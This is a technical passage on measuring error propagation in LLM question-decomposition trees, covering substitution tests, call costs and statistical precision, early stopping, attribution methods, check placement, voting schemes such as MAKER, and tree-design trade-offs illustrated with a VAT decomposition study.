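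Jiang and colleagues then corrected an error as soon as it appeared but left the earlier error that had caused it in the text. In 84% of cases, they traced at least one new error within the next 15 steps to the uncorrected one. In a second experiment, they copied a run after a small tree of errors had formed, corrected the source error in one copy, and let both continue. The corrected copy ended up with 58% fewer errors per tree, and its trees were about half as deep.

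There is no null replay to compare the 84% with. Some new errors would probably have appeared within 15 steps even if the earlier error had been corrected, and the published results don't show how many. The model also identified the causal links by reading the text. Its decisions agreed with those of human experts on 94% of 500 pairs, but the experts were reading the same text. The errors came from second or later attempts at a problem within one trace, where errors led to new ones faster than in first attempts. The 84% also isn't a fatal-error fraction, because some of the new errors may not have affected the final answer.

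The second experiment gives a clearer comparison because the two copies differed only in the correction. Correcting the source didn't remove the errors it had already caused, which may be one reason some growth continued. In a decomposition tree, rerunning every node that used the corrected subanswer would replace those errors too.

Suppose the root question is where a certain basketball player and his wife were born. If the first subanswer names the wrong player, both birthplaces will probably be wrong. Correcting the player and rerunning the later nodes fixes the root answer, and so does correcting both birthplaces. Correcting only one birthplace leaves the root answer wrong, so correcting them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

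## How many runs are needed and what they cost

A substitution test reruns only the ancestors of the replaced node, so deeper nodes need more reruns. The table lists the number of reruns for a 31-node tree in which every parent combines two subanswers and the leaves are four levels below the root. Each rerun is one model call.

| Levels below the root | Nodes | Ancestors of each node | Calls to test every node once |
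|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 30 | | 98 |

A continuation is one pass from the replaced subanswer through all its ancestors to the root. One continuation from every node takes 98 calls, so five substitutes at each node with five continuations each take 98 × 25 = 2,450 calls.

Null replays, in which the original subanswer stays, take far fewer calls because the same set can be used for all five substitutes at a node. Siblings can also share a set, since they have the same ancestors, as long as neither subquestion uses the other's answer. Rerunning the ancestors once for each of the tree's 15 sibling pairs takes 49 calls, so five null replays per pair add 245 calls, bringing the total to 2,695.

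Rerunning the whole tree for each continuation would take 30 × 25 × 31 = 23,250 calls before any null replays. A chain of 31 steps falls in between, at 11,625 calls, because replacing an early step means rerunning nearly the whole chain.

The next table shows how the cost grows with depth, again with 25 continuations per node or pair and no null replays. The last column counts only pairs in separate branches, because replacing a node hides any change below it.

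| Levels below the root | Nodes | One node at a time | Whole tree each time | Every pair of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 850 | 5,250 | 6,525 |
| 4 | 31 | 2,450 | 23,250 | 47,725 |
| 5 | 63 | 6,450 | 97,650 | 289,725 |
| 6 | 127 | 16,050 | 400,050 | 1,576,125 |

Each extra level of the tree multiplies the cost of testing single substitutions by 2.5 to 3 and the cost of testing pairs by 5 to 7. Testing every pair is rarely affordable except in small trees.

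These figures are for one tree. Testing 100 trees with 31 nodes each would take about 270,000 calls. Published experiments have reached this size. Von Recum and colleagues sampled 2.9 million continuations in total, including 168,000 per model for their mathematics problems.

### How precise a small test is

Suppose an experimenter inserts a wrong subanswer in 20 trees and the root answer becomes wrong in 6. The observed rate is 30%, but the Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that works well with small samples, runs from about 15% to 52%. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are

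[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Twenty runs are too few to call a node safe. Even if none of the 20 root answers becomes wrong, the true rate of wrong answers could be about 14%, since a rate that high would still give 20 right answers in a row about 5% of the time. This is a one-sided limit, and the two-sided Wilson interval goes up to 16%.

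Subtracting the null replay adds uncertainty. If 1 of 20 null replays is wrong, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 47 points. Shah puts a bootstrap interval on such differences by redrawing samples from the observed runs many times to see how much the result varies. This works poorly when all the runs agree. If no root answer is wrong in either group, every redrawn sample gives a difference of zero, so the interval has no width.

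Precision improves slowly. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 10 points takes about 80 independent runs, and to within 5 points about 320.

### More trees or more continuations

Twenty continuations of one tree show how that tree behaves, but they say little about other trees. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance of a model's score into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. For a test with T trees and K continuations of each, the same separation gives

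variance of the average = B/T + C/(T × K)

B is the variance between trees in how often the substitution makes the root answer wrong, and C is the average variance between continuations of the same tree. Adding trees reduces both terms, while adding continuations per tree reduces only the second.

In an invented example, the average rate is 30%, B is 0.12 and C is 0.09. The table shows the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true average) for four ways to allocate 100 continuations.

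| Trees | Continuations of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.8 |

For a fixed number of continuations, spreading them over more trees never makes the average less precise. But a new tree also costs 31 calls to record, compared with four for another continuation from a leaf. Taking this into account, the best number of continuations per tree is

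K = √[(C/B) × (cost of a new tree / cost of a continuation)]

In the example, this is √(0.75 × 31/4), or about 2.4, so two or three continuations per tree would be best.

Data from ordinary benchmarks support starting with more questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzes MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. The spending plan based on that analysis therefore uses all the available questions before varying the prompt. A plan that only adds questions stops improving when they run out. For trees, the equivalent would be varying the wording of the recomposition instructions once there are no more trees to test.

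Repeated continuations matter more if the experimenter averages the absolute sizes of effects. Noise might make a node with no effect measure +10 points in one tree and −10 in another. The ordinary average is zero, but the average absolute size is 10 points, and adding trees won't correct this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for models that grade answers. With a fixed number of calls, more repeats reduce the noise that enters quadratically but not the noise that enters linearly.

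### When repeats are worth paying for

Comparing two conditions on the same trees removes the variation in how difficult the trees are, though not the variation in how much the substitution affects them. Suppose 100 trees are each run once with a substitute and once as a null replay, and the root answer is wrong in 30 of the substitute runs and 10 of the null replays. If 8 trees are wrong in both, the standard error of the 20-point difference would be 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 if the two sets of runs came from unrelated trees.

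In paired comparisons between models, Wang found that variance between repeated answers was usually larger than variance between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem reduces it further to 2 to 4.

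This makes repeats more attractive than the previous example suggests, particularly for comparing two recomposition instructions on the same trees. The rule still holds, because 100 trees with one pair of runs each are at least as informative as 20 trees with five pairs each. But when C is much larger than B, the difference is small and may not justify recording 80 more trees.

Some repeats are also needed to show how precise a result is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed set of 880 programming tasks with five planned runs of each. If the five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator who runs each task only once can't know this. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. The fewer disagreements they find between the two runs, the narrower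 the confidence interval.

They tested this on recorded results from a programming benchmark. The intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the score on the chosen tasks and planned runs, not new tasks. In a substitution test, running a second continuation for a quarter of the trees could show whether one continuation per tree is enough for those trees. Generalizing to other trees still requires a large sample of trees.

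### Variation at a temperature of zero

Repeated runs are needed even at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested identical prompts at this setting on two small, older models. GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Different wording doesn't always change an answer, but in a tree it becomes input to the next recomposition and might change the answer there.

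*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes running GPT-5, which has no adjustable temperature, three times on 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of them. Similarly, the overall fraction of fatal errors could stay about the same across runs while the labels on individual nodes change.

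Shah's system reports how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action instead of assuming that it will. Shah also observes that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, replays exactly. For hosted models, alternating substitution runs with null replays is sensible because any change the provider makes partway through will then affect both groups about equally.

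### Testing many nodes at once

If none of the 30 nodes tested had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1.5 nodes would appear to matter on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. Testing the 367 pairs of nodes in separate branches would produce 18 false alarms on average.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the test for each of the 30 nodes has to reach 0.17%. Five continuations of one substitute and five null replays are too few to meet that threshold. Even the most extreme result, five wrong root answers against none, has a probability of 0.8% under a standard exact test if the substitute has no effect. An alternative is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged nodes, which suits a first screening better.

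The problem also affects Shah's point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero. If ten irrelevant steps follow the decisive one, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule has a 40% chance of picking one of them. Shah doesn't describe a correction for this.

A related bias appears when the experimenter reports only the most harmful node. The largest of 30 noisy estimates is probably too high, even if the node does matter. Fresh runs of that node give a less biased estimate.

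### Testing fewer nodes

Leaves account for 64 of the 98 calls, so testing only some of them saves the most calls. Making one substitution at each of 4 of the 16 leaves, 4 of the 8 nodes above them, and every node in the two levels below the root takes 38 calls. The estimated average for the tree is unbiased if the nodes are chosen at random within each level, with each tested leaf counted as four and each tested node in the level above counted as two. However, if a single leaf is critical, there is a 75% chance that it won't be tested.

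It also helps to sample separately by type of subquestion, such as looking up a fact or doing a calculation, and to spend more runs on types with more varied results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluations, proposes two stages for this. A small pilot estimates the standard deviation for each question, and the remaining runs are then divided in proportion:

runs for question i = remaining runs × (standard deviation of i / sum of all the standard deviations)

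This procedure can underestimate how often rare fatal errors occur. If the root answer becomes wrong in 20% of runs, a pilot of five runs has a 33% chance of finding no wrong answers. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no more runs and its estimated rate stays at zero. Questions with at least one wrong answer in the pilot get more runs, which correct their estimates, so the overall estimate is biased downward. Giving every group a minimum number of runs in the second stage reduces this bias.

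Another plan is to screen all the nodes with a few runs each and retest the suspicious ones. One continuation for each of five substitutes takes 490 calls. Retesting six leaves with 25 new continuations each takes another 600, for a total of 1,090 instead of 2,450, not counting null replays. If the experimenter retests only nodes that produced a wrong root answer, the screening again misses a third of the nodes that produce one 20% of the time. The final estimate should use only the new runs, because the screening selected nodes partly for wrong root answers that occurred by chance.

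To screen nodes with less compute, one could have a model read the log or use REPA's predictions from local responses, again adding a few random nodes.

### Stopping early

The number of runs doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. The program calculates a 97% credible interval, which has a 97% probability of containing the true score if the statistical model is right. By default, it stops when this interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. Optstop can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval.

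Pilditch tested the program on nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned runs each. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the final scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings were 59% to 84% for answers marked right or wrong, and 93% to 97% for continuous scores, which contain more information per run. If a substitution test records only whether the root answer is wrong, its savings should be nearer the lower range.

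Substitution tests usually start with far fewer than 2,000 runs per node, so there are fewer runs to save. For a rate near 30%, a 97% confidence interval 5 percentage points wide would take about 1,600 independent runs, so most tests would need a looser target.

Early stopping can miss rare failures, because the estimate quickly looks precise if the first runs contain no fatal errors. Pilditch guards against the equivalent problem, a model that rarely succeeds, by treating the interval as five times wider when the estimated score is below 1%. The nine evaluations didn't test this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. Substitution tests should use the same caution when the estimated rate of wrong root answers is near zero.

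The intervals can also miss the true value more often than intended. In one simulation of right-or-wrong scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The runs should be done in random order, because an experimenter who tests all the leaves first might stop before reaching the nodes near the root.

Stopping as soon as an effect looks significant is worse than stopping at a chosen precision. Checking five times, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

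Stopping a continuation before it reaches the root is usually not a useful way to save compute. Cheng and colleagues prove that if a run's outcome appears only at its last step, unfinished runs provide no information about the score. A tree allows an exception when an ancestor returns exactly its recorded text after the substitution. The nodes above it then receive the same input as in the original run, so the experimenter can, without introducing bias, stop there and use a null replay that started from that ancestor. Stopping when only the conclusion matches does introduce bias, since a changed explanation could still affect the next step.

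### Using probabilities instead of sampled answers

If the root's recomposition returns only Yes or No, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer from the model instead of sampling answers. For a node directly below the root, one call then gives the rate of wrong answers, which would otherwise take hundreds of continuations to estimate precisely. For a leaf, reading the probabilities removes only the noise from the final step, because the three recompositions before it are still sampled.

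At a temperature of 1, the average probability of a wrong answer equals the rate at which the model would give one. At other temperatures, the experimenter has to adjust the probabilities first. A larger bias arises if the model normally reasons before answering, because forcing an immediate answer removes its chance to correct the error. The result then describes a solver that doesn't reason first. Many providers of hosted models also don't make these probabilities available.

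The probabilities can vary between identical calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares several models, graphics processors and batch sizes, and finds that this variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A recomposition whose answer has a probability in that middle range is therefore worth repeating a few times, even if nothing is sampled.

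### Replacing several subanswers in each run

The experimenter can change several subanswers at random in each run, so that every run provides information about many nodes. They then fit one statistical model that assigns a weight to each node.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed such a model, AttriCoT, for reasoning traces. They divide the question, reasoning and answer into units, remove units, and measure how the log probability of each later unit changes. The fitted model is a sum:

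log probability of a unit = constant + weights of the earlier units that are present

After each removal, the model calculates how likely the existing text is, without writing new text, so one pass measures the removal's effect on every later unit. The method needs one pass per unit.

By default, however, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, so each fitted weight is the difference between the log probabilities with and without that unit. A variant called AttriCoT-2x doubles the number of passes by also removing random pairs of units. This usually improved the results only slightly. On GSM8K problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the score from 231.0 to 232.4, where the score measures how far the log probability falls when the highest-ranked units are removed.

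On the same problems, a masking method from Bogdan and colleagues scored at most 195.6, and the best ranking by a language model that read the trace scored 135.8. The test somewhat favors AttriCoT because both use the same kind of removal and the same log probability. On logic puzzles, the masking method came close to AttriCoT and slightly beat it for one of the four models.

A larger gain is possible in principle for a decomposition tree. Suppose an experimenter has 2,400 calls to test the 16 leaves. Replacing one leaf at a time allows 25 continuations per leaf and 25 null replays per pair of siblings. Replacing a random half of the leaves each time requires rerunning all 15 nodes above them, so it allows only 160 runs, but each run provides information about every leaf. If the effects are additive and the noise is the same in both designs, the variance of each estimated effect is about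 a third as large when half the leaves are replaced at once.

Effects in a tree often aren't additive, which biases the weights. For the earlier questions of whether both bands, or either band, formed before 2005, testing all four combinations of right and wrong dates equally often gives each date a fitted weight of 0.5. But replacing one date alone has an effect of 1 on the "both" question and 0 on the "either" question. Replacing only a few leaves per run brings the weights closer to these single effects but reduces the savings. Wei and colleagues list the simple linear form as a limitation.

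AttriCoT also measures the effect of removing text, not the effect of an error in it. The later text stays as the model originally wrote it, so the method can't show whether the model would correct a mistake or carry it into new text. Its weights can help choose which nodes to test with wrong answers, but they aren't fatal-error fractions.

### Interventional step credit

Interventional step credit goes further by changing the model instead of the text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, designed it to find reasoning steps that a model could leave out. They score each step as follows:

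1. Give the model the reasoning before the step and have it answer immediately.
2. Make a modified copy of the model by training it for five updates to be less likely to write the step, while keeping its other behavior close to the original.
3. Give the copy the same earlier reasoning and measure how much its confidence in the answer from step 1 has changed.

credit = |original confidence − confidence after training|

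Confidence is the average log probability of the words in the answer. Neither model writes any further reasoning, which removes the noise of new continuations and prevents either model from making up for the lost step later.

Li and colleagues tested whether the credit predicts changes in sampled answers. They took one high-credit step and one low-credit step from each of 100 reasoning traces, and compared how often the answer changed with the modified copy and with the original model. The original model's rate serves as a null replay. The increase over that rate was much larger for high-credit steps, in models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar after removing either kind of step, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

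Training a separate copy for every step takes a lot of compute. To avoid repeating it, Li and colleagues scored 1,000 correct traces per model and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which steps rank in the top 40%. This predictor needs no further interventions, but any errors in the original scores can carry over into its predictions. Its training data also includes only correct traces on mathematics problems.

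The credit is a biased stand-in for a substitution test. Its absolute value counts a loss of confidence in a wrong answer the same as a loss of confidence in a right one. It uses the answer the model gives before writing the step, which may differ from its final answer. The training may also suppress more or less than the intended step. Most importantly, the credit measures whether the model relies on being able to produce a step, whereas a wrong subanswer in a tree is text that the next node reads, so a recomposing model that doesn't need a date might still accept a wrong one.

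## Using fatal-error fractions to design a tree

A node ruins the root answer if its subanswer is wrong and the error is fatal. If e is the node's natural error rate and f is its fatal-error fraction, this happens with probability e × f. The root answer is right if no node ruins it, so multiplying over all n nodes gives an estimate for the whole tree:

P(root wrong) ≈ 1 − (1 − e₁f₁)(1 − e₂f₂) … (1 − eₙfₙ)

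Suppose that 40 nodes each give a wrong answer 2% of the time and that the root makes no mistakes in its own recomposition. If every error is fatal, the root answer is wrong in 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55% of runs. If only a quarter of the errors are fatal, e × f is 0.5% and the root answer is wrong in 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18% of runs. Reducing failures to 5% of runs would require an error rate at each node of 0.13% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

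The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Errors at different nodes occur independently.
- An error does the same damage whether or not other subanswers are wrong.
- The inserted errors used to measure f resemble the node's own errors.
- e counts only mistakes that a node makes when its inputs are right, and f measures the total effect. Each mistake then counts once, at its source, together with everything it causes.

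The root's recomposition also counts as a node, with f = 1. For nodes whose null replays often fail, f needs a small correction. If 10% of null replays go wrong, a substitute can spoil only the other 90%, so a measured effect of 0.8 gives f = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

### Which nodes to check first

When e × f is small for every node, removing all of a node's errors lowers the root's failure rate by about that node's e × f. Dividing this value by the cost of checking the node gives a number for ranking the nodes.

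| Node | e | f | e × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of several subanswers | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| Leaf | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% |

The leaf is wrong five times as often as the merge, but the merge's errors cause twice as many wrong root answers, so the merge is the better one to check first if both checks take the same effort. If checking the merge takes three times as much effort, the leaf is the better one to check first.

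Judging a subquestion requires both its error rate e and its fatal-error fraction f. Suppose the date for The Shins is wrong in 10% of runs, and 15% of those errors are fatal because they put the band after Paramore. Asking only whether The Shins formed before 2004 might give a wrong answer in 1.5% of runs, all of them fatal. The second question has a lower error rate and a higher fatal-error fraction, but the product of the two is 1.5% for both questions.

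Real checks miss some errors and spoil some right answers. If a check corrects a share d of the wrong answers and makes a share h of the right ones wrong, the gain is

gain = f × [e × d − (1 − e) × h]

assuming that the errors it introduces are as harmful as the ones it removes. With d = 80% and h = 1%, checking the merge gains 0.62 percentage points and checking the leaf gains 0.71, which reverses their order. With h = 2%, checking the merge makes the tree worse. An unreliable check is therefore better used where errors are common.

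While developing Sherlock, Ro and colleagues saw some checks lower accuracy. One check sampled several answers and had a judge model write out the majority answer. This lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 70.5% on HotpotQA and from 65.8% to 39.7% on a set of tool-use tasks, partly because the judge's output often didn't follow formatting instructions. When the same judge only picked one of the sampled answers, accuracy rose to 75.5% on HotpotQA and 71.4% on the tool-use tasks.

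### Sherlock's placement rule

Ro and colleagues turned their vulnerability data into a simple rule. Sherlock checks the final node, then the first, and then the middle nodes in order of how many inputs they have, until its budget of k checks runs out. A budget is necessary because a single check could cost up to 53 times as much as the unchecked call.

Sherlock reports an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over workflows without checks. This includes the benefit of having any checks at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the placement rule. The paper also reports 26.0% lower checking costs than AFlow, a method that searches for good workflows by trial, but attributes this mainly to how Sherlock chooses the type of check for each node.

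Only one experiment isolates placement. It compared Sherlock's rule with random and evenly spaced placement, keeping the budget and the method of choosing checks the same. Sherlock's rule consistently gave higher accuracy, but Ro and colleagues don't state by how much. Placement seems to help, but its share of the 18.3% is unknown. The workflows also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, and a stronger model would make fewer errors for checks to find.

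The rule depends only on the shape of the workflow, so it can be applied to an untested workflow. However, it ignores natural error rates, because the vulnerability data came from injecting the same mix of faults at every node. In a decomposition tree, it would rank the root's recomposition first, then the step that writes the subquestions, then the widest merges, and the leaves last. That is a reasonable starting order, but a leaf that looks up an obscure fact may belong higher once its error rate is known.

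Checks also take time. Sherlock lets later nodes start while a check is still running, and discards their work if the check changes the answer too much. This shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks. A tree suits this method because a changed subanswer invalidates only the nodes that depend on it.

### When every step has to be right

In some tasks, every error is fatal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the goal was to produce all of them without a mistake. Here f is 1 at every step, so the only way to improve the result is to lower e.

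Their system, MAKER, gives each model call a single move to make. The call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong calls agree with each other, the vote picks the right answer with probability

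P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of s, the number of steps, gives the chance that the whole solution is right. For example, if a single call is wrong 1% of the time, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in 96 million. All 1,048,575 steps are then right with a probability of about 99%. The expected cost is

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

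where c is the cost of one call and v is the share of answers that MAKER doesn't discard. In the example, with nothing discarded, this is about 4.1 calls per step, or 4.3 million in total. The lead needed to keep the same chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Larger subtasks make voting much more expensive, because two long sequences of moves rarely match at every move. Giving each call m moves multiplies the cost by roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At a 1% error rate and a 95% target, 100 moves per call would double the total cost, and 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000. But the formula assumes a fixed cost per move, so it leaves out the savings from repeating the instructions less often.

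MAKER also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate was about 10% in answers longer than roughly 700 tokens and about 0.1% in shorter ones. With these filters and a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini completed the puzzle without an error.

This was one run on a task that suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplied a working strategy, and each step had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If a model usually wrongly gives 2007 for The Shins, more votes make 2007 more likely to win.

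Nodes whose errors are less often fatal need fewer votes. At an error rate of 10%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about nine times less likely. A node with f = 0.1 can therefore use a lead about one vote smaller than a node with f = 1 and produce fatal errors about as rarely.

### How deep to make the tree

Each extra level adds nodes that can go wrong, but it also adds recompositions that can stop errors from lower levels. Suppose every node in a tree of two-way merges has a 2% error rate, and each recomposition passes on a share r of the errors that reach it. Errors d levels below the root then have a fatal-error fraction of rᵈ. The table shows how often the root answer is wrong, including errors made at the root.

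| Levels below the root | Nodes | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 26% | 17% | 8% |
| 4 | 31 | 47% | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 63 | 72% | 41% | 11% |

At r = 0.5, each level has twice as many nodes as the one above it, but an error in any one node is half as likely to make the root answer wrong. A new level therefore adds only about two percentage points to the root's error rate. If recomposition stops fewer than half of the errors, each new level adds more than the one above it.

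Splitting a question is worthwhile only if the parts are easy enough to offset the risk of error in the extra steps. Suppose a leaf is wrong 10% of the time. If it is split into two subquestions and a merge, each wrong 2% of the time, and any error makes the parent's answer wrong, the parent is wrong 5.9% of the time. If the subquestions are each wrong 3% of the time and the merge 5%, the parent is wrong 10.6% of the time, slightly more often than the original leaf.

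*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) varied how finely a fixed task was split. Claude Haiku 4.5 determined the value-added tax on 40 invented sales through five subtasks: classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer owes the tax. A program with the tax rules supplied the right answers. Santos divided the subtasks among one, two, three or five workers, each a model role with its own prompt, and ran every case five times. The middle columns show where the 200 runs in each row first went wrong.

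| Workers | Country | Rate | Who owes the tax | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 72% |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 83% |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 83% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 39 | 77% |

Dividing the work reduced mistakes about the country. With five workers, however, mistakes accumulated in the last subtask, where one worker had to reconcile four records it hadn't written. This pattern is plausible but uncertain, because the 11-point gain from one worker to two was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and the confidence interval for the 6-point gap between two workers and five included zero.

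### How wide to make the merges

Wider merges reduce the number of recompositions but make each one harder. Combining 16 leaves takes 15 two-way merges, five four-way merges, or one merge of all 16. If every merge error is fatal and two-way merges are wrong 2% of the time, the 15 merges make 26% of root answers wrong. Four-way merges do better if each is wrong less than 5.9% of the time, and a single merge does better if it is wrong less than 26% of the time.

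An experimenter can measure these rates by giving the model correct subanswers and counting how often it merges them incorrectly. Sherlock found that nodes with many inputs are more vulnerable, but this finding concerns the damage after a fault. A wide merge may also have a different error rate, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

### Duplicated subquestions

When two branches need the same fact, a tree can include one shared lookup or a separate lookup in each branch. If one wrong copy is enough to ruin the root answer, sharing is safer, because one lookup has fewer chances to go wrong than two. If the root answer fails only when both copies are wrong, as when the question is whether either band formed before 2005, separate lookups are safer.

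Asking twice helps less if the two copies tend to fail on the same questions, as calls to the same model may. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that was wrong both times. Over the full million steps, however, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent, unless the system discarded long and badly formatted answers. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. They suggest paraphrasing the prompt to make repeated errors less likely.

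The safest way to use a duplicate question in a tree is as a check. The program asks the question in two different wordings, compares the answers, and asks again if they disagree. It then passes the agreed answer to both branches, so they can't work from conflicting answers.

### Rules for accepting subanswers

A tree can also check each subanswer and retry until one passes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure that makes up to R attempts at each step, keeps the first result that passes, and abandons the task if none does. It shows that more retries don't make the accepted results more accurate, as long as the model and the check stay the same.

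Suppose a model answers a subquestion correctly 80% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 72 right and 6 wrong answers pass, so 7.7% of accepted answers are wrong. One attempt leaves the node without an answer 22% of the time. Three attempts reduce this to about 1%, but the first answer to pass is still wrong 7.7% of the time.

If α is the highest error rate among accepted answers at any step and ρ is the highest rejection rate, both measured when the earlier steps are right, the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

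[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

To keep the failure rate below a target δ in the worst case, α must therefore be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). With a target of 10%, this limit is 1.05% for 10 steps, 0.26% for 40 and 0.11% for 100, so a check that is good enough for a small tree can be too weak for a large one.

This guarantee treats every accepted error as fatal. Liu and colleagues note that a system able to repair errors may tolerate more of them. If only a quarter of accepted errors are fatal, and the other assumptions of the root-failure estimate hold, the limit for 40 steps rises from 0.26% to about 1.05%. Designers who measure the fatal-error fraction may therefore find that a tree doesn't need the strictest check.

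Stricter checking takes more attempts on average because it accepts fewer answers. Requiring several noisy checks to all agree can make acceptance very rare in a long task. A majority vote avoids this if the checks are good enough at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One result from the tax study seems to conflict with the claim about retries. When Santos forced the single worker's first attempt to time out, the restarted runs were right 88% of the time instead of 72%, and used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Santos attributes the gain to selection among repeated attempts that had to pass validation. But the ordinary runs had to pass the same validation, and the timeouts did not depend on whether an attempt was good, so retries under the same conditions should have left accuracy at 72%. Either the restart changed the conditions, or part of the gain in this exploratory comparison was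 chance.

An accepted subanswer should also contain only what the check covered. Liu and colleagues point out that checking an answer doesn't verify the reasoning passed along with it. In their experiments, models solved a second math problem 57.2% of the time when given the answer to a first problem, and 58.3% when also given the reasoning. But the two problems were unrelated, so the small difference is weak evidence about trees in which later nodes need the earlier working. The experiments also continued after failed checks, so they don't test the guarantee.

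### When errors are not independent

The product can underestimate accuracy if errors cluster in hard questions, because several errors then spoil the same root answer. Santos makes this point about a version of the formula in which every error is fatal, but adds that mistakes in passing work between workers can lower accuracy. The study doesn't publish the accuracy of each subtask, so its results can't be compared directly with the product.

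Errors cluster strongly by type of sale. A single worker was right on 96% of domestic sales, 70% of sales between businesses in different countries, 62% of sales to foreign consumers, and 60% of invoices with mixed items. If the five subtasks were equally reliable and independent within each type of sale, each would be right 93.4% of the time on average. Multiplying the five averages would give a predicted final accuracy of 71%, close to the actual 72%.

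The same clustering would matter much more in a larger tree. With 40 subtasks of the same reliability, the product based on the average would predict that 6% of final answers are right, while calculating each type of sale separately and averaging the results gives 20%. Estimating failure rates separately for easy and hard kinds of question is therefore better, although this study's ten cases per type are too few for precise estimates.

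Errors can also cause other errors. Liu and colleagues describe this with a rough model in which each earlier failure makes later ones more likely:

qₜ ≈ q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q is the failure rate of a step whose inputs are all correct, qₜ is the observed failure rate at step t, and c is the strength of the effect. They don't fit c to data. With invented values of q = 2% and c = 0.05, the 40th step fails 13% of the time, and the average failure rate over the 40 steps is 6%.

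If we used that 6% as e and treated every error as fatal, we would predict that 92% of root answers are wrong. The right figure is still 55%, because the first error in any run occurs while all the inputs are right, and the chance of getting through 40 such steps without an error is 0.98⁴⁰. Inherited errors only add wrong subanswers to runs that have already failed. An engineer who takes error rates from ordinary logs without separating out inherited errors will therefore overestimate the risk of a wrong root answer. Santos's counts of where runs first went wrong avoid this problem. With five workers, 193 runs reached the last subtask without an earlier recorded error, and 39 of them (20%) failed there.

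Santos also planted a wrong record at one subtask in each case. The record had the right format but a wrong decision, supported by a rule that didn't apply.

| Workers | Right without the planted record | Right with it | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 40.5% | 44% |
| 2 | 83% | 34.5% | 58% |
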